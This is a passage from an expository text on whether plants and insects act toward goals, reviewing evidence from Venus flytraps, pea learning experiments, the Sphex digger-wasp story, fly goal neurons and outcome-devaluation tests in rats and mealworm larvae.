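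Many things besides insects can set off these responses. An experimenter's touches start digestion in an empty trap, and an electric pulse can shut an untouched one. In *Thermal petiole wounding triggers trap closure in Dionaea muscipula*, Bergstrom and Helfrich (2026) shut traps by burning the leaf stalk with a soldering iron. When Böhm and colleagues sprayed open traps with the active form of jasmonate, the traps slowly closed and released digestive fluid. When they instead treated traps with a chemical that blocks jasmonate, even 60 signals caused no significant change in the activity of the genes they measured, so a treated trap would presumably fail to digest a struggling insect.

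The series of thresholds prevents some wasteful mistakes. If a raindrop shuts a trap, nothing keeps moving inside, so the trap makes few enzymes. Chemicals from real prey also help keep digestion going. But each of these safeguards is another response to a cue. *How (not) to Talk to a Plant* (2024) describes the flytrap as an automaton reading a string of 1s and 0s, in which each 1 is a signal. That makes it a scripted agent with a short memory, much like *E. coli*.

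### Did peas learn to follow a fan?

A plant that learned where to expect light would be harder to describe as a scripted agent. *Learning by Association in Plants* (Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues, 2016) reported that pea seedlings could learn this, using a method adapted from Ivan Pavlov's work with dogs. Each seedling grew in the dark at the bottom of a Y-shaped pipe. Three times a day for three days, a fan blew down one arm for 90 minutes, and a blue light came on for an hour, overlapping with the last 30 minutes of the fan. For some seedlings the fan and the light were always in the same arm, and for others they were always in opposite arms. The researchers kept changing which arm the light was in, so only the fan predicted where it would be.

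By the fourth day, the seedlings had almost reached the fork. The researchers then ran the fan without the light. They placed the fan so that a seedling that had learned the pairing of fan and light would grow away from the arm where it had last received light.

All 19 control seedlings, which had no fan that day, grew into the arm where the light had last been. Of the 13 seedlings trained with the fan and light together, 8 grew toward the fan, while 9 of the 13 trained with them in separate arms grew away from it. In a second experiment, 11 of 18 seedlings trained during their usual daytime grew toward the fan. Seedlings trained outside those hours did no better than their controls.

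A simpler explanation is that the fan may have disrupted the seedlings' growth toward the last light, in which case about half would have entered each arm by chance. Altogether, 28 of the 44 seedlings trained in the daytime grew as the learning hypothesis predicted, and tossing a coin 44 times gives at least 28 heads about 5 per cent of the time. The published tests gave much stronger results because they compared the seedlings with controls that always grew toward the last light. Gagliano and colleagues had checked that a fan didn't attract or repel seedlings, but they used a light in both arms, so the check couldn't reveal such disruption.

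Markel (2020) raised the same possibility in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants* and repeated the experiment with more plants. An observer who took no other part in the experiment scored the plants without knowing how they had been trained.

| Comparison | Gagliano and colleagues | Markel |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and light together: trained plants and controls | 13 and 10 | 61 and 60 |
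| Probability of a difference this large by chance | 0.0027 | 0.335 |
| Fan and light apart: trained plants and controls | 13 and 9 | 42 and 40 |
| Probability of a difference this large by chance | 0.0017 | 0.387 |

Markel found no sign of learning, but the control plants in this replication grew only slightly more often toward the last light than away from it, so any effect of training would have been hard to detect. Markel also excluded about 40 per cent of the plants because they had grown too fast or too slowly, and used a different variety of pea because the original wasn't available.

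Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, replied that Markel's set-up couldn't test for learning because the light wasn't an effective stimulus. Markel answered in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'* (2020) that the differences between the set-ups couldn't explain the failure. Cvrčková and Konrádová, in *Associative learning in plants*, suggest that the kind of light the seedlings grew under may have mattered.

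If the light didn't work properly, Markel's result is weak evidence that peas can't learn. But it also doesn't strengthen the original evidence, which was already compatible with disruption by the fan. FORRT's *Learning by Association in Plants*, an entry in a database of replications, lists only Markel's attempt. MINT Lab's *A case study of learning in plants* describes 11 problems that its researchers and their colleagues had when they tried to repeat the experiment. The pipes are also opaque, so nobody can see how a seedling grows before it enters an arm. *Vegetal memory through the lens of transcriptomic changes* (2024) still presents the 2016 result as a demonstration that peas can form associations.

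### Newer claims about learning and counting

Some later studies have measured gene activity instead of growth. *Short-term transcriptional memory and association-forming ability of tomato plants* (2025) reports that after a single session combining ultrasound with drought, ultrasound alone produced the same gene response as drought. *Sound as a stimulus in associative learning for heat stress in Arabidopsis* (2020) reports a similar effect after pairing music with heat, but notes that the music alone might have caused it. To rule that out, researchers need control plants that receive both stimuli, with the same amount of music, but at unrelated times so that there is no pairing to learn.

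Vishton and Bartosh (*Can Mimosa pudica Plants Enumerate Light Exposure Events?*, 2025) kept mimosas, which move their leaves in a daily rhythm, in a dark tent for 74 days and lit it for 12 hours on two days out of every three. Within about 15 days, the plants were moving more in the hours before the lights came on than in the same hours before a dark day. Over the whole period, the average movement scores were 0.89 and 0.90 before the two lit days and 0.84 before the dark one.

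The plants might have been following a 72-hour rhythm, so Vishton and Bartosh shortened each day to 20 hours. The pattern continued from the first shorter cycle, which they took as evidence that the plants were tracking the number of light periods. However, this phase had only six cycles, and the difference in movement before lit and dark days was not statistically significant. No control group stayed on the old schedule. Two periods of light also deliver more light than one, so the plants may have been responding to the total amount of light.

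In a final phase, day length varied at random between 10 and 32 hours, changing after each cycle. The pattern appeared when days lasted 12 to 24 hours. This makes a fixed rhythm a less likely explanation, but Vishton and Bartosh measured the movement of the whole group and can't say how many plants contributed. They call for replication with more controls.

### Intelligence, representation and consciousness

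The plant biologist Anthony Trewavas has long argued that plants are intelligent. In Vishton and Bartosh's summary of the view, networks of chemical signals inside cells can also produce the flexible responses that people usually credit to neurons. Plants have about a thousand protein kinases, enzymes broadly like a bacterium's CheA, and their pathways can work like a computer's logic gates. The philosophers Paco Calvo and Miguel Segundo-Ortin go further and treat plant sentience as an open question that deserves experiments. Lincoln Taiz, Jon Mallatt and several other biologists reply that plants neither have nor need consciousness.

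These positions conflict less than they seem to, because much of the evidence concerns flexible behaviour, which both sides accept. A shoot returns to nearly vertical from many starting angles, and a flytrap makes more enzymes when its prey struggles more. Shoots are therefore goal-directed in the broad sense. If "intelligent" means only that a plant usefully adjusts its behaviour to its circumstances, Trewavas is right. But *E. coli* is also intelligent by that definition, and we can't infer from it whether a plant represents what it is growing toward.

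Evidence of representation is much weaker. By the looser standard that would count methylation in *E. coli* as representation, a flytrap's fading record of its first signal could represent a recent touch, but it doesn't represent food. The pea experiment bears on the question more directly, so the doubts about it matter a lot. A seedling that grew toward an arm where light was due but not yet present would need some inner state connecting the fan with light.

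Even a successful replication would not show that peas are goal-directed in the narrow sense. The light came on at set times whatever the seedlings did, so they could not learn that growing in a certain direction brings light. Gagliano and colleagues also didn't test whether a trained seedling would ignore the fan if it already had all the light it could use.

Some writers have tried to use the same learning experiments to answer whether plants are conscious. *Debunking a myth*, by Mallatt, Taiz and colleagues, separates Pavlov's kind of learning, in which one stimulus comes to predict another, from a more advanced kind, in which an animal changes its behaviour because of the results. The pea experiment tested only for Pavlov's kind. The paper also cites a review of older studies, mostly from the 1960s. That review found mixed results and no successful replication of the positive ones. Markel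 would regard learning in plants as a major discovery, but says that learning doesn't imply conscious experience. *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution* (2026) is sympathetic to the idea of plant memory, but also says that memory doesn't imply consciousness like ours.

Ether stops a Venus flytrap from closing when touched. *Ether anesthetics prevents touch-induced trigger hair calcium-electrical signals excite the Venus flytrap* (2022) attributes this to ether keeping the signal in a touched hair from exciting the rest of the trap. Some advocates of plant consciousness cite the effect as evidence because ether also makes people unconscious, but explaining why the trap stays open does not require supposing that the plant has lost awareness, since the signal to close never reaches the trap.

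## Fixed sequences in insects and the digger wasp experiment

A Venus flytrap only has to shut and digest, but a digger wasp has to complete several steps in the right order. She digs a burrow, catches an insect, paralyses it with her sting, carries it home, lays an egg and closes the entrance. She could get the order right through a behavioural chain, in which each act creates the situation that triggers the next.

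In 1941 the Dutch biologist Gerard Baerends described part of such a chain in *Ammophila*, a wasp that feeds its larvae on caterpillars. It starts when a female arrives at her burrow with a caterpillar:

1. She puts the caterpillar down beside the burrow.
2. She digs the entrance open and goes in head first.
3. She backs out and turns round above ground, so that she faces the place where she left the caterpillar.
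4. She grabs the caterpillar and drags it in backwards.

The wasp doesn't have to remember which step she has reached, because the situation in front of her triggers the right one. Herbert, the robot that collected soda cans, worked similarly, since its arm started moving when its wheels stopped. The wasp can also recover from some accidents. If the caterpillar rolls away while she is underground, nothing triggers step 4. She looks for the caterpillar and carries it back, which returns her to step 1. A machine replaying a recorded series of movements would try to grab the caterpillar even though it was gone.

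The weakness is that step 1 always leads to step 2. If somebody moves the caterpillar every time the wasp goes inside, a wasp that strictly follows the chain will never get the caterpillar into the nest.

An animal can perform actions in a fixed order and still rely on memory. A poison frog with tadpoles on its back sets off for a pool, inspects it, leaves the tadpoles there and goes home. *Induced parental care in a poison frog* likens this sequence to the behaviour of digger wasps and explains that the frog uses long-term memory to find its way.

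### The story of the mindless wasp

In 1963 the engineer Dean Wooldridge described the digger wasp *Sphex* in a popular book about the brain. The wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it on the threshold, goes inside, comes out and drags the cricket in. If somebody moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the threshold and goes in alone again. Wooldridge wrote that an experimenter had once moved the cricket forty times, always with the same result. He compared the behaviour to a computer's subroutines.

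The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter quoted the passage in his *Scientific American* column in 1982. He coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical. Dennett had been using the story since 1973, and in discussing free will in *Elbow Room* (1984), he used it to express the worry that people might be sphexish too, only less obviously.

The story seems to describe an ideal perturbation test. To stock the nest, the wasp needs to pull the cricket straight in, but her rule requires another trip inside first. Like the blue-shooting robot in front of its hologram, she repeats an act that has already failed to get the job done.

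Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced Wooldridge's account to a 1931 book by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells. The source paragraph also describes an American wasp that dragged her prey straight into the burrow after it had been moved a few times. Wooldridge left out this wasp. He also left out the name of the naturalist who invented the test, which made the story harder for his readers to check.

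### What the wasps actually did

The naturalist was Jean-Henri Fabre, who published his results in France in 1879. One yellow-winged *Sphex* went down alone forty times, and the other wasps he tested in her colony were just as persistent. Fabre then tried a second colony some distance away. After he had moved the cricket two or three times, a wasp there seized it by its antennae and dragged it in, and her neighbours did the same, some sooner and some later. The next day, in a third place, the wasps went down alone again every time he moved the cricket.

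Fabre decided that the quick wasps were a minority, but didn't explain why. The conclusion suited his belief that God had given each species a fixed set of instincts. In *More Hunting Wasps*, Fabre reports that another wasp, *Tachytes*, also kept going down into her burrow alone however often he moved her prey.

George and Elizabeth Peckham, American entomologists who accepted Darwin's theory, expected insects to vary more in their behaviour. They tested one great golden digger wasp with a grasshopper. On the first day she went down into her burrow alone four times, then dragged the grasshopper in. The next day she took it in after they had moved it four times. On the last day of the experiment she went down alone seven times before taking it in, so if she had learned that the visit was unnecessary, she had not retained it.

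Baerends repeated the test with caterpillars, and Walter Teschner repeated it with several species in 1959. Jane Brockmann published the most systematic version in 1985, using 31 great golden digger wasps. She moved each wasp's prey to 15 places in random order, up to 8 centimetres from the entrance and in four directions.

| Experimenter | Wasp | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre | Yellow-winged *Sphex*, first colony | One wasp went down alone 40 times |
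| Fabre | Yellow-winged *Sphex*, second colony | Broke out, the first after two or three moves |
| The Peckhams | One great golden digger wasp | Broke out after four to seven moves |
| Baerends | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Broke out after up to 20 |
| Teschner | *Ammophila sabulosa* | Broke out after three or four at most |
| Teschner | One *Podalonia affinis* | Broke out after 15 |
| Brockmann | 31 great golden digger wasps | 12 repeated the visit all 15 times, 10 broke out, 5 gave up searching and 4 did not finish for other reasons |

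Brockmann retested 14 wasps. Four stayed in the loop and five broke out, which is too few to show whether experience had helped. (Keijzer doesn't say what the other five did.)

In the first test, 10 wasps broke out of the routine and 12 repeated the visit all 15 times. If every wasp had the same chance of breaking out at each move, that chance would be about 4 per cent, and roughly one wasp in five would still be going down alone after 40 moves. On that assumption, Fabre's wasp could have been fairly ordinary, and might have broken out if he had continued the test. The real chance probably varies between wasps and between moves, but an experiment that stops after 15 or 40 moves can't show that a wasp would repeat the visit for ever.

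Letrud (2020), in *Acquiesced and unrefuted*, lists the inflexible *Sphex* among his examples of scientific myths, meaning claims that academic publications spread far more widely than the evidence justifies. He suspects that well under 100 peer-reviewed publications repeat it, which makes it a small myth by his standards. Some teaching material repeats it too, such as NC State University's *Case Study* on sand wasps, which uses Fabre's test to illustrate innate behaviour and calls the wasp's behaviour highly rigid. Many of these wasps do loop for a long time, and in Brockmann's first test slightly more wasps repeated every visit than broke out, but the claim that all of them loop endlessly is a myth.

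Keijzer suggests two reasons why the story has lasted. Fabre could use it to separate insects from people, and Dennett could use it to argue that people are mechanisms too, so neither side had much reason to question it. The story also makes the wasp seem to change from an agent into a machine when the experimenter takes control of her. Keijzer cites an experiment in which people stopped seeing moving shapes as alive once they could start the display themselves.

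### Why a wasp might go back inside

Another trip into the burrow may serve a purpose. Brockmann thought that prey easily gets stuck if a wasp pulls it in backwards, and that repositioning it and going in again was almost certainly an adaptation to this problem. Teschner noticed that some wasps use the visit to turn round, going in head first and coming out head first, ready to grab the prey. To skip the visit, such a wasp has to turn at the entrance, which is a new movement for her.

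The burrow may also have changed. Great golden digger wasps sometimes share nests and fight when they meet inside, so the Encyclopedia of Life suggests that a wasp carrying prey takes a risk if she enters without looking first. Parasites are another danger. *A solitary ground-nesting wasp truncates its parental investment* (Rosenheim, 2021) reports that females of *Ammophila dysmica*, which stock each nest with one or two caterpillars, cut provisioning short when they detected parasites.

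A check can be worth making even if it rarely finds anything. If going inside takes 10 seconds and the nest took five hours of work, checking saves time overall when it saves the nest more than once in 1,800 visits. A wasp that was inside a minute ago has less reason to look again, but a parasite could have entered while she was fetching her cricket.

If these explanations are right, the cricket test is a poor way to tell whether a wasp is following a fixed rule or pursuing an end, because both may require another visit to the burrow. However, the wasps that stopped repeating the sequence got their prey in without another visit, so it can't always be necessary.

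### What an inspection changes

*Ammophila* also makes longer inspections on days when she arrives without prey. Baerends and his future wife found that a female stocks each nest in three phases. She first leaves one caterpillar and an egg, then closes the nest and works on another nest. After a day or more she returns without prey, looks inside, and later brings one or two caterpillars. On a later day she inspects the nest, brings a final batch of three or more, and seals it permanently.

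Baerends replaced natural burrows with plaster ones that he could open to count the caterpillars and change their number. The wasps adjusted how much food they brought to the size of the larva and the amount of food left. What a wasp found on one inspection affected her behaviour for the rest of that day and even the next. She therefore has an internal record of the nest's needs, which lasts much longer than the few seconds of memory that *E. coli* uses.

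In *Deconstructing the nesting cycle of a progressive provisioning wasp*, Oi, Moreno-Medina and colleagues (2026) studied the heath sand-wasp, *Ammophila pubescens*, on two heaths in Dorset. They offered paralysed caterpillars to 277 females at the start or end of four phases of nesting.

| Phase | Accepted at the start | Accepted at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Digging a nest | 0 of 93 | 30 of 33 |
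| Laying an egg | 7 of 12 | 29 of 30 |
| Inspecting | 3 of 25 | 21 of 25 |
| Bringing more food | 19 of 33 | 25 of 26 |

Before an inspection, 22 of 25 wasps refused the caterpillar, either ignoring it or dropping it about 10 centimetres away. Afterwards, often less than a minute later, 21 of 25 took one. Oi and colleagues conclude that accepting prey depends on what the wasp learns inside.

These figures alone don't prove that, because acceptance rose between the start and end of every phase. Simply having been inside the nest might trigger a wasp to take prey, as in a behavioural chain, whatever the nest contained. The plaster nests are better evidence, because when Baerends changed their contents, the wasps' behaviour changed too. Females of this species also abandon nests with parasites and delay feeding if the egg hasn't hatched.

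Oi and colleagues also measured gene activity in the brains of 34 wasps. Those inspecting a nest differed most from the rest, with more activity in genes linked to learning and memory, but there were only four of them. Even fast-reacting genes take about 5 to 15 minutes to respond, so some of the difference may have arisen before these wasps opened their nests.

### Keeping track of nine nests

A female heath sand-wasp can look after up to nine nests at once, each with one offspring, and the average was 4.8 nests in a sample of 189 females. Jeremy Field and colleagues followed these wasps on a heath in Surrey, where the wasps dig in bare sand among hundreds of other females' nests. According to the University of Exeter, only 1.5 per cent of 1,293 food deliveries went to another female's nest.

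The mothers generally fed their offspring in order of age, which makes starvation less likely. Cosmos reports that they chose the nest with the eldest in 81 per cent of cases. A random choice between two nests would pick the eldest 50 per cent of the time, and less often with more nests. When a mother found a dead larva, she laid a new egg and moved that nest to the end of the feeding order. Mothers made more mistakes when they had more offspring or when a death had changed the order.

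The researchers also swapped the first caterpillar for a larger one while some mothers were preparing a nest. These mothers waited longer before bringing more food and started other nests in the meantime. Field said in the university's announcement that the wasps remember what they fed their young. But the study's abstract, which appears in Neuroscience News' *Wasp Mothers Juggle Nests with Memory That Rivals Human Scheduling*, attributes the delay to the mothers looking into the nest again and responding to what the larva needed, rather than to a memory of the first meal. The mothers used memory for the nests' locations and the feeding order. They relied on memory when opening a nest would expose the larva to parasites, and looked again when the risk was lower.

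Field says that nobody yet knows how the wasps do this. A wasp could get the order right by following a fairly simple rule, such as returning to the nest where she laid an egg longest ago. That rule would also send a nest with a replacement egg to the back of the queue. Even so, she would need to store something about each nest, including its location. A stored location that guides her back to a nest she can't see is a goal representation, like the destination in Toto's map. But it represents a place in the sand, and it doesn't follow that she also represents a well-fed larva or the adult wasp it will become.

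### A full ration from each mother

Other experiments show wasps following rules that can fail to achieve their purpose. *Role specialization and reproductive division of labour at the origin of eusociality* (Field, 2025) describes an experiment on mud-daubers, which put all the food into a nest cell before the egg hatches. When researchers removed some of the food, the mothers didn't replace it. They seemed to supply a fixed amount without checking how much was there.

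Extra food can also go unnoticed. In *Brood parasites that care*, Field, Savill and Foster (2023) studied heath sand-wasps that replaced the eggs in other females' nests with their own. The owner sometimes replaced the intruder's egg in turn, and the two could go back and forth up to eight times. The intruder usually fed the offspring, often alongside the owner. When both fed them, each female brought as much food as a mother working alone, and the offspring grew correspondingly heavier.

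Field's simplest explanation is that each mother judges how much food the larva has had by how much work she has done. Normally nobody else feeds the larva, so her own effort is a good guide. When a second female also brings food, following this rule no longer gives the larva the right amount, but both mothers still follow it. This is a better perturbation test than moving a cricket, because the second ration would probably have done more good in another nest. Field considers whether the extra food might protect against starvation, but thinks starvation is rarely a serious risk for solitary wasps.

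A mother's own effort can't be the whole explanation, because mothers replaced at least some of the food that experimenters removed from *Ammophila* nests, even though they had already done the work of bringing it. Perhaps inspections reveal shortages more reliably than surpluses, or perhaps the timing of the second female's deliveries matters. Experimenters could find out by adding caterpillars just before an inspection in some nests and just after it in others.

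### Detours in *Portia*

The rule of thumb about horizontal lines that Okasha describes may not fully explain how *Portia* spiders make their detours. In 2016 Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson tested *Portia* and related spiders on a tower from which they could see two boxes, one containing prey. To reach a box, a spider had to climb down, lose sight of the prey and choose between two walkways. The spiders chose the walkway to the prey more often than the other, even when they had to pass the wrong one first.

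A rule about horizontal lines could still explain how a spider picks a route while it is looking at the prey. But once the prey is out of sight, something in the spider has to preserve the result. The spider might store the prey's position, the route, or only the direction to set off in, and we can't tell which from its choice of the correct walkway.

### What repetition can show

When a wasp goes down alone for the fifteenth time, we learn that putting the prey at the entrance still triggers a visit, even after fourteen earlier visits. This is useful information about one step in her behaviour, but it doesn't show that she has no representation of the nest, since Wei Dai's grid robot also kept repeating a useless act although it represented its goal.

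Each time the cricket disappears, the wasp finds it and brings it back to the threshold. By Nagel's standard of persistence, getting the cricket to the threshold is goal-directed in the broad sense, although the wasp fails to get it into the nest.

Breaking out of the loop doesn't prove that a wasp understands the problem either. Suppose that her tendency to go inside starts at 1, falls by a fixed percentage after each visit, and stops producing visits when it drops below 0.5. If it falls by 20 per cent each time, she goes in alone four times and then pulls the prey straight in. If it falls by 3.5 per cent, she goes in alone 20 times. Different rates of decline could therefore explain the difference between Teschner's two species of *Ammophila*, even if neither represents a stocked nest.

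Baerends explained the escapes similarly. He thought that a wasp is always in some internal state that allows only certain actions. The state for drawing in a caterpillar allows only a few, so she tends to repeat them, but she can eventually switch to another action allowed by that state.

The behaviour of one of Teschner's wasps, number 91, is harder to explain by fading alone. Her burrow was on a steep sandy slope, and six times she failed to grab her caterpillar quickly enough after turning round. On the seventh attempt she held it by the middle instead of the front, pulled it up above the entrance, and used her legs to stop it sliding while she turned. This looks like a solution to the problem, but she was only one wasp and might have tried the new grip by chance.

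Behaviour is stronger evidence of a stored target when an animal heads for something it can't currently sense. The heath sand-wasp does this when she returns to a nest under bare sand. Nobody has yet identified the neurons that hold her memory of the nest, but researchers have recorded signals in fly brains that represent the direction the fly is trying to go.

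## Insects that store a target and track its value

A fruit fly can keep walking in one direction for hundreds of body lengths by holding a distant landmark, such as the sun, at a constant angle. Each fly picks its own direction, apparently at random. If something turns it off course, it usually turns back, so it must keep some record of its chosen direction while it faces another way. Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, identified neurons that signal this direction. Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, studied how the same circuit turns the fly.

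Both teams held flies in place on a small ball that floated on air. When a fly tried to turn, the ball rolled and a computer rotated the scene around the fly. The scene contained a single bright bar, which served as the sun. Three groups of neurons do most of the work:

- Compass neurons (EPG cells) signal the fly's heading. A patch of activity moves around a ring in the brain as the fly turns.
- Goal neurons (FC2 cells) signal the direction the fly is trying to follow, also by the position of a patch of activity.
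- Steering neurons (PFL3 cells) receive both signals and turn the body.

While a fly walks in its chosen direction, the compass and goal signals agree, so recording them can't show which is which. Mussells Pires and colleagues therefore made the bar jump by 90 degrees and held it there for two seconds. The compass signal moved by about 90 degrees, but the goal signal on average stayed where it was. This result comes from 31 trials in 12 flies. The researchers counted only trials in which the fly then turned back, because otherwise they couldn't assume that it still had the same target.

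### How the fly compares two directions

Each steering neuron adds a signal about heading to a signal about the target. If *H* is the heading and *G* is the target direction, its response is roughly:

*f*(cos(*H* − *h*) + *d* cos(*G* − *g*))

Here *h* and *g* are the heading and target to which that neuron responds most strongly, *d* is the relative strength of the target signal, and *f* is a curve that exaggerates large inputs. The steering neurons form 12 pairs, each with one neuron that turns the fly right and one that turns it left. Both neurons in a pair have the same *g*, but *h* is about 67.5 degrees to the left of *g* for the right-turning neuron and about 67.5 degrees to the right for the left-turning neuron.

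Suppose for simplicity that *f* squares its input, and let *e* be how far the fly is facing to the right of its target. Adding up the two sides gives:

- right-turning neurons: a constant + 12*d* cos(*e* + 67.5°)
- left-turning neurons: the same constant + 12*d* cos(*e* − 67.5°)
- right minus left: about −22*d* sin *e*

If the fly faces 30 degrees too far right, the result is −11*d* and the fly turns left. If it faces 30 degrees too far left, the result is +11*d* and the fly turns right. This is negative feedback, as in a thermostat, and it works for any target direction. The curve that Mussells Pires and colleagues measured in real neurons isn't a simple square, but their model also produces a turning signal shaped like a sine wave.

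Under this formula, a fly facing directly away from its target would get no signal to turn, because the sine of 180 degrees is zero. Westeinde and colleagues found that real flies turn quickly in this position, and traced the difference to a fourth group of neurons, the PFL2 cells, which are most active when the fly faces away from its target. When the researchers stimulated these cells, flies turned in an unpredictable direction and, if they had been walking forward, stepped back. The cells apparently speed up turning without setting its direction, which keeps the fly from getting stuck facing away from its target.

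### Giving an insect a new target

A signal that matches a target may not steer anything. Some neurons in Webb's cricket robot looked like a song recogniser but did not play that part in its behaviour. To test whether the goal neurons steer the fly, Mussells Pires and colleagues made them sensitive to light and aimed a laser at one of two places in the group. The places were about half the group's width apart, which should correspond to targets about 180 degrees apart. The flies' headings differed by 166 degrees on average between the two places. Flies without the light-sensitive protein did not switch directions in this way.

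The researchers also gave flies a target to remember. They blew air at each fly from a fixed direction for 30 seconds, and it turned to face the wind. After they stopped the air and moved the bar by 180 degrees, flies typically turned back to the direction the wind had come from, and could hold that heading for several minutes. When the researchers blocked the output of the compass neurons, flies still faced the wind while it was blowing but no longer returned to its direction after it stopped. A fly can turn toward a blowing wind using only a rule like the one in Braitenberg's vehicles, but it needs a record of the wind's direction to return to it later.

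Monarch butterflies have similar neurons. Beetz, Kraus and el Jundi (2023), in *Neural representation of goal direction in the monarch butterfly brain*, recorded neural activity in butterflies flying in a simulator with an artificial sun. When the sun moved, the butterflies usually changed their heading to keep it at the same angle. The researchers then gave 17 of them small electric shocks whenever they flew within 90 degrees of their chosen direction. The butterflies chose new directions, on average about 130 degrees from the old ones.

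Of the 65 neurons recorded throughout, 20 changed their tuning when the butterfly adopted a new direction but not when the sun moved. Another 13 did the opposite, as expected of compass neurons. In one example, a goal neuron began to change before the butterfly changed course. Nobody stimulated these neurons, so the evidence that they steer the animal is weaker than it is for the fly.

### Finding the way back to a smell

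A fly that walks out of a trail of scent can't smell which way to go back. In *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila*, Siliciano, Minni and colleagues (2026) let flies walk in the dark in wind from a constant direction. A computer added the smell of cider vinegar whenever the fly was inside a virtual corridor 50 millimetres wide.

The flies followed one edge. They stayed in the smell for about five seconds at a time, walked out, and came back in further along. Some wandered hundreds of millimetres away, but their return paths were shorter and straighter than their outward paths. Simulated flies that took the same kinds of steps and turns in random order took much longer to get back.

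The researchers removed a slanting corridor of vinegar scent while the flies were outside it. The flies headed in the direction that had previously taken them back, and continued for hundreds of millimetres past the point where they should have reached the scent. They did not search around the spot where they had last smelled vinegar, the way flies search after losing a drop of sugar. This suggests that they had stored a direction but not a distance or a place. A stored direction still works if the scent drifts, and the flies could follow a corridor that moved 20 millimetres away each time they left it.

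The goal neurons began to signal the direction of the corridor several seconds before the fly turned that way. Silencing them made flies worse at following the edge. A single session of experience could also change the stored direction. After flies smelled vinegar while walking a different way, they were better at following a corridor that slanted in the opposite direction.

### What the goal signal leaves out

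The goal neurons' activity represents a goal, because it stands for a direction the fly may not be facing and helps steer the fly toward it. This activity can also be wrong, as it presumably was after the corridor disappeared. The memory of *E. coli*, by contrast, holds no target.

But the signal represents only a direction. The same pattern of activity could steer a fly toward vinegar, back to where the wind came from, or in whatever direction a laser set. The pattern's position doesn't encode what the fly will gain, and in the laser experiment flies followed the direction even though there was nothing to gain.

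Some other part of the brain may record the benefit. Westeinde and colleagues found that flies corrected their course vigorously at some times and ignored the same disturbance at others. They suggest that flies might steer more strongly when a target is valuable, but they did not vary a target's value. The goal neurons may not store the direction for long. Mussells Pires and colleagues saw these neurons' signal drift while the fly's longer-term direction seemed unchanged, so the memory may lie in the connections that feed into the neurons.

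Webb's warning about crickets, that a neuron doesn't represent a target merely because it passes a signal toward the legs, applies here too. Mitchell and Webb (2026), in *A framework for constructing insect steering circuits*, use the term "goal neurons" but show how little such a neuron needs to contain. Their smallest circuit has three compass neurons, six steering neurons and three goal neurons. Each goal neuron connects to one left-turning and one right-turning neuron, and its "direction" is the midpoint between the headings those two prefer. If it were connected to different steering neurons, the same activity would send the insect another way.

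A researcher can read an angle from a fly's goal neurons, but no part of the fly needs to do so. The neurons' activity strengthens one side of the steering circuit until the fly has turned far enough, which is a good reason not to imagine a little map with a destination marked on it. "Representation" is still a meaningful word here, because the fly's signal has two properties that the wire from an ear to a leg in a simple vehicle lacks: it can stay the same while the fly's heading changes, and moving it changes where the fly goes.

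### Testing whether an animal wants the outcome

Experiments on steering can't show whether an insect acts because it values a result. Psychologists faced the same problem with rats. Goodman (2021), in *Place vs. Response Learning*, recounts how Clark Hull advised researchers to think of an animal as a "completely self-maintaining robot". Hull thought that food strengthens the link between seeing a lever and pressing it, and that the rat then presses without expecting anything. His rival Edward Tolman thought that rats learn what to expect and act on it. Either theory can explain why a trained rat presses the lever, so the pressing alone doesn't show which is right.

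Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson found a way to separate the two explanations in 1981. Their method, outcome devaluation, has three steps:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for a particular food.
2. With no lever available, the rat eats the same food and the experimenters make it ill.
3. The lever returns, but pressing it produces no food.

Rats that had come to dislike the food pressed the lever less than rats that had not. The third step gives the rat no chance to learn that pressing now leads to something unpleasant, so the rat has to combine what it learned about the lever with what it learned separately about the food.

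A simple calculation shows the difference. Suppose that a press produces food half the time and the rat values the food at 10:

- before the illness: 0.5 × 10 = 5
- after the illness, if the food is now worth −10: 0.5 × −10 = −5

A rat that uses this calculation stops pressing at once. If training has only built up a tendency to press, with a strength of 5, that strength stays at 5 because nothing has changed the link between the lever and pressing.

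The two numbers in the multiplication correspond to Heyes and Dickinson's two criteria. The instrumental criterion is that the animal knows how its action affects the outcome, and the goal criterion is that it wants that outcome. Devaluation tests the goal criterion. To test the instrumental criterion, experimenters can give the rat food whether or not it presses and see whether it stops pressing.

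Behaviour that meets both criteria is goal-directed in the narrow sense, but it may later become what researchers call a habit. After a lot of practice, an animal such as a rat may keep pressing a lever for food it no longer wants.

### Mealworms, apple and lemon

In *Goal-directed behavior in Tenebrio molitor larvae*, Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2024) adapted the test for mealworms, the larvae of a beetle. They put each larva in a Y-shaped maze with a slice of apple at the end of one arm. All 27 larvae learned to choose that arm in at least four out of five trials, and 20 still did so the next day.

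The researchers divided these 20 into two groups of ten and moved them to a dish. One group got a drop of lemon, which mealworms dislike, straight after eating apple. The other group got lemon after wheat bran. Back in the maze, with no food in it, the larvae chose as follows:

| | Lemon after apple | Lemon after bran |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the trained arm on the first trial | 0% | 100% |
| Average over all trials after devaluation | 14.5% | 58% |

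The larvae that had tasted lemon with bran gradually stopped choosing the arm, as we would expect once the arm no longer led to food. The others avoided it from the start, although nothing bad had ever happened to them there. In a pilot experiment, larvae that had come to reject one food still accepted another, so the lemon had not simply made them unwilling to eat.

With ten animals in each group, a complete split like the one on the first trial would occur by chance only about once in 90,000 experiments. The small sample is therefore a bigger problem for generalising than for ruling out luck. Another laboratory needs to repeat the experiment, because all the larvae came from one shop, one laboratory tested them, and a small uncontrolled difference in how the groups were treated could affect every animal in a group.

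A more serious objection is that the larvae may have learned about a place rather than an action. In Pavlovian learning, a cue that comes before food can become attractive in itself. If the arm became attractive because it was paired with apple, it could lose its attraction when apple did. The larva would then track the apple's value without knowing that turning left leads to apple.

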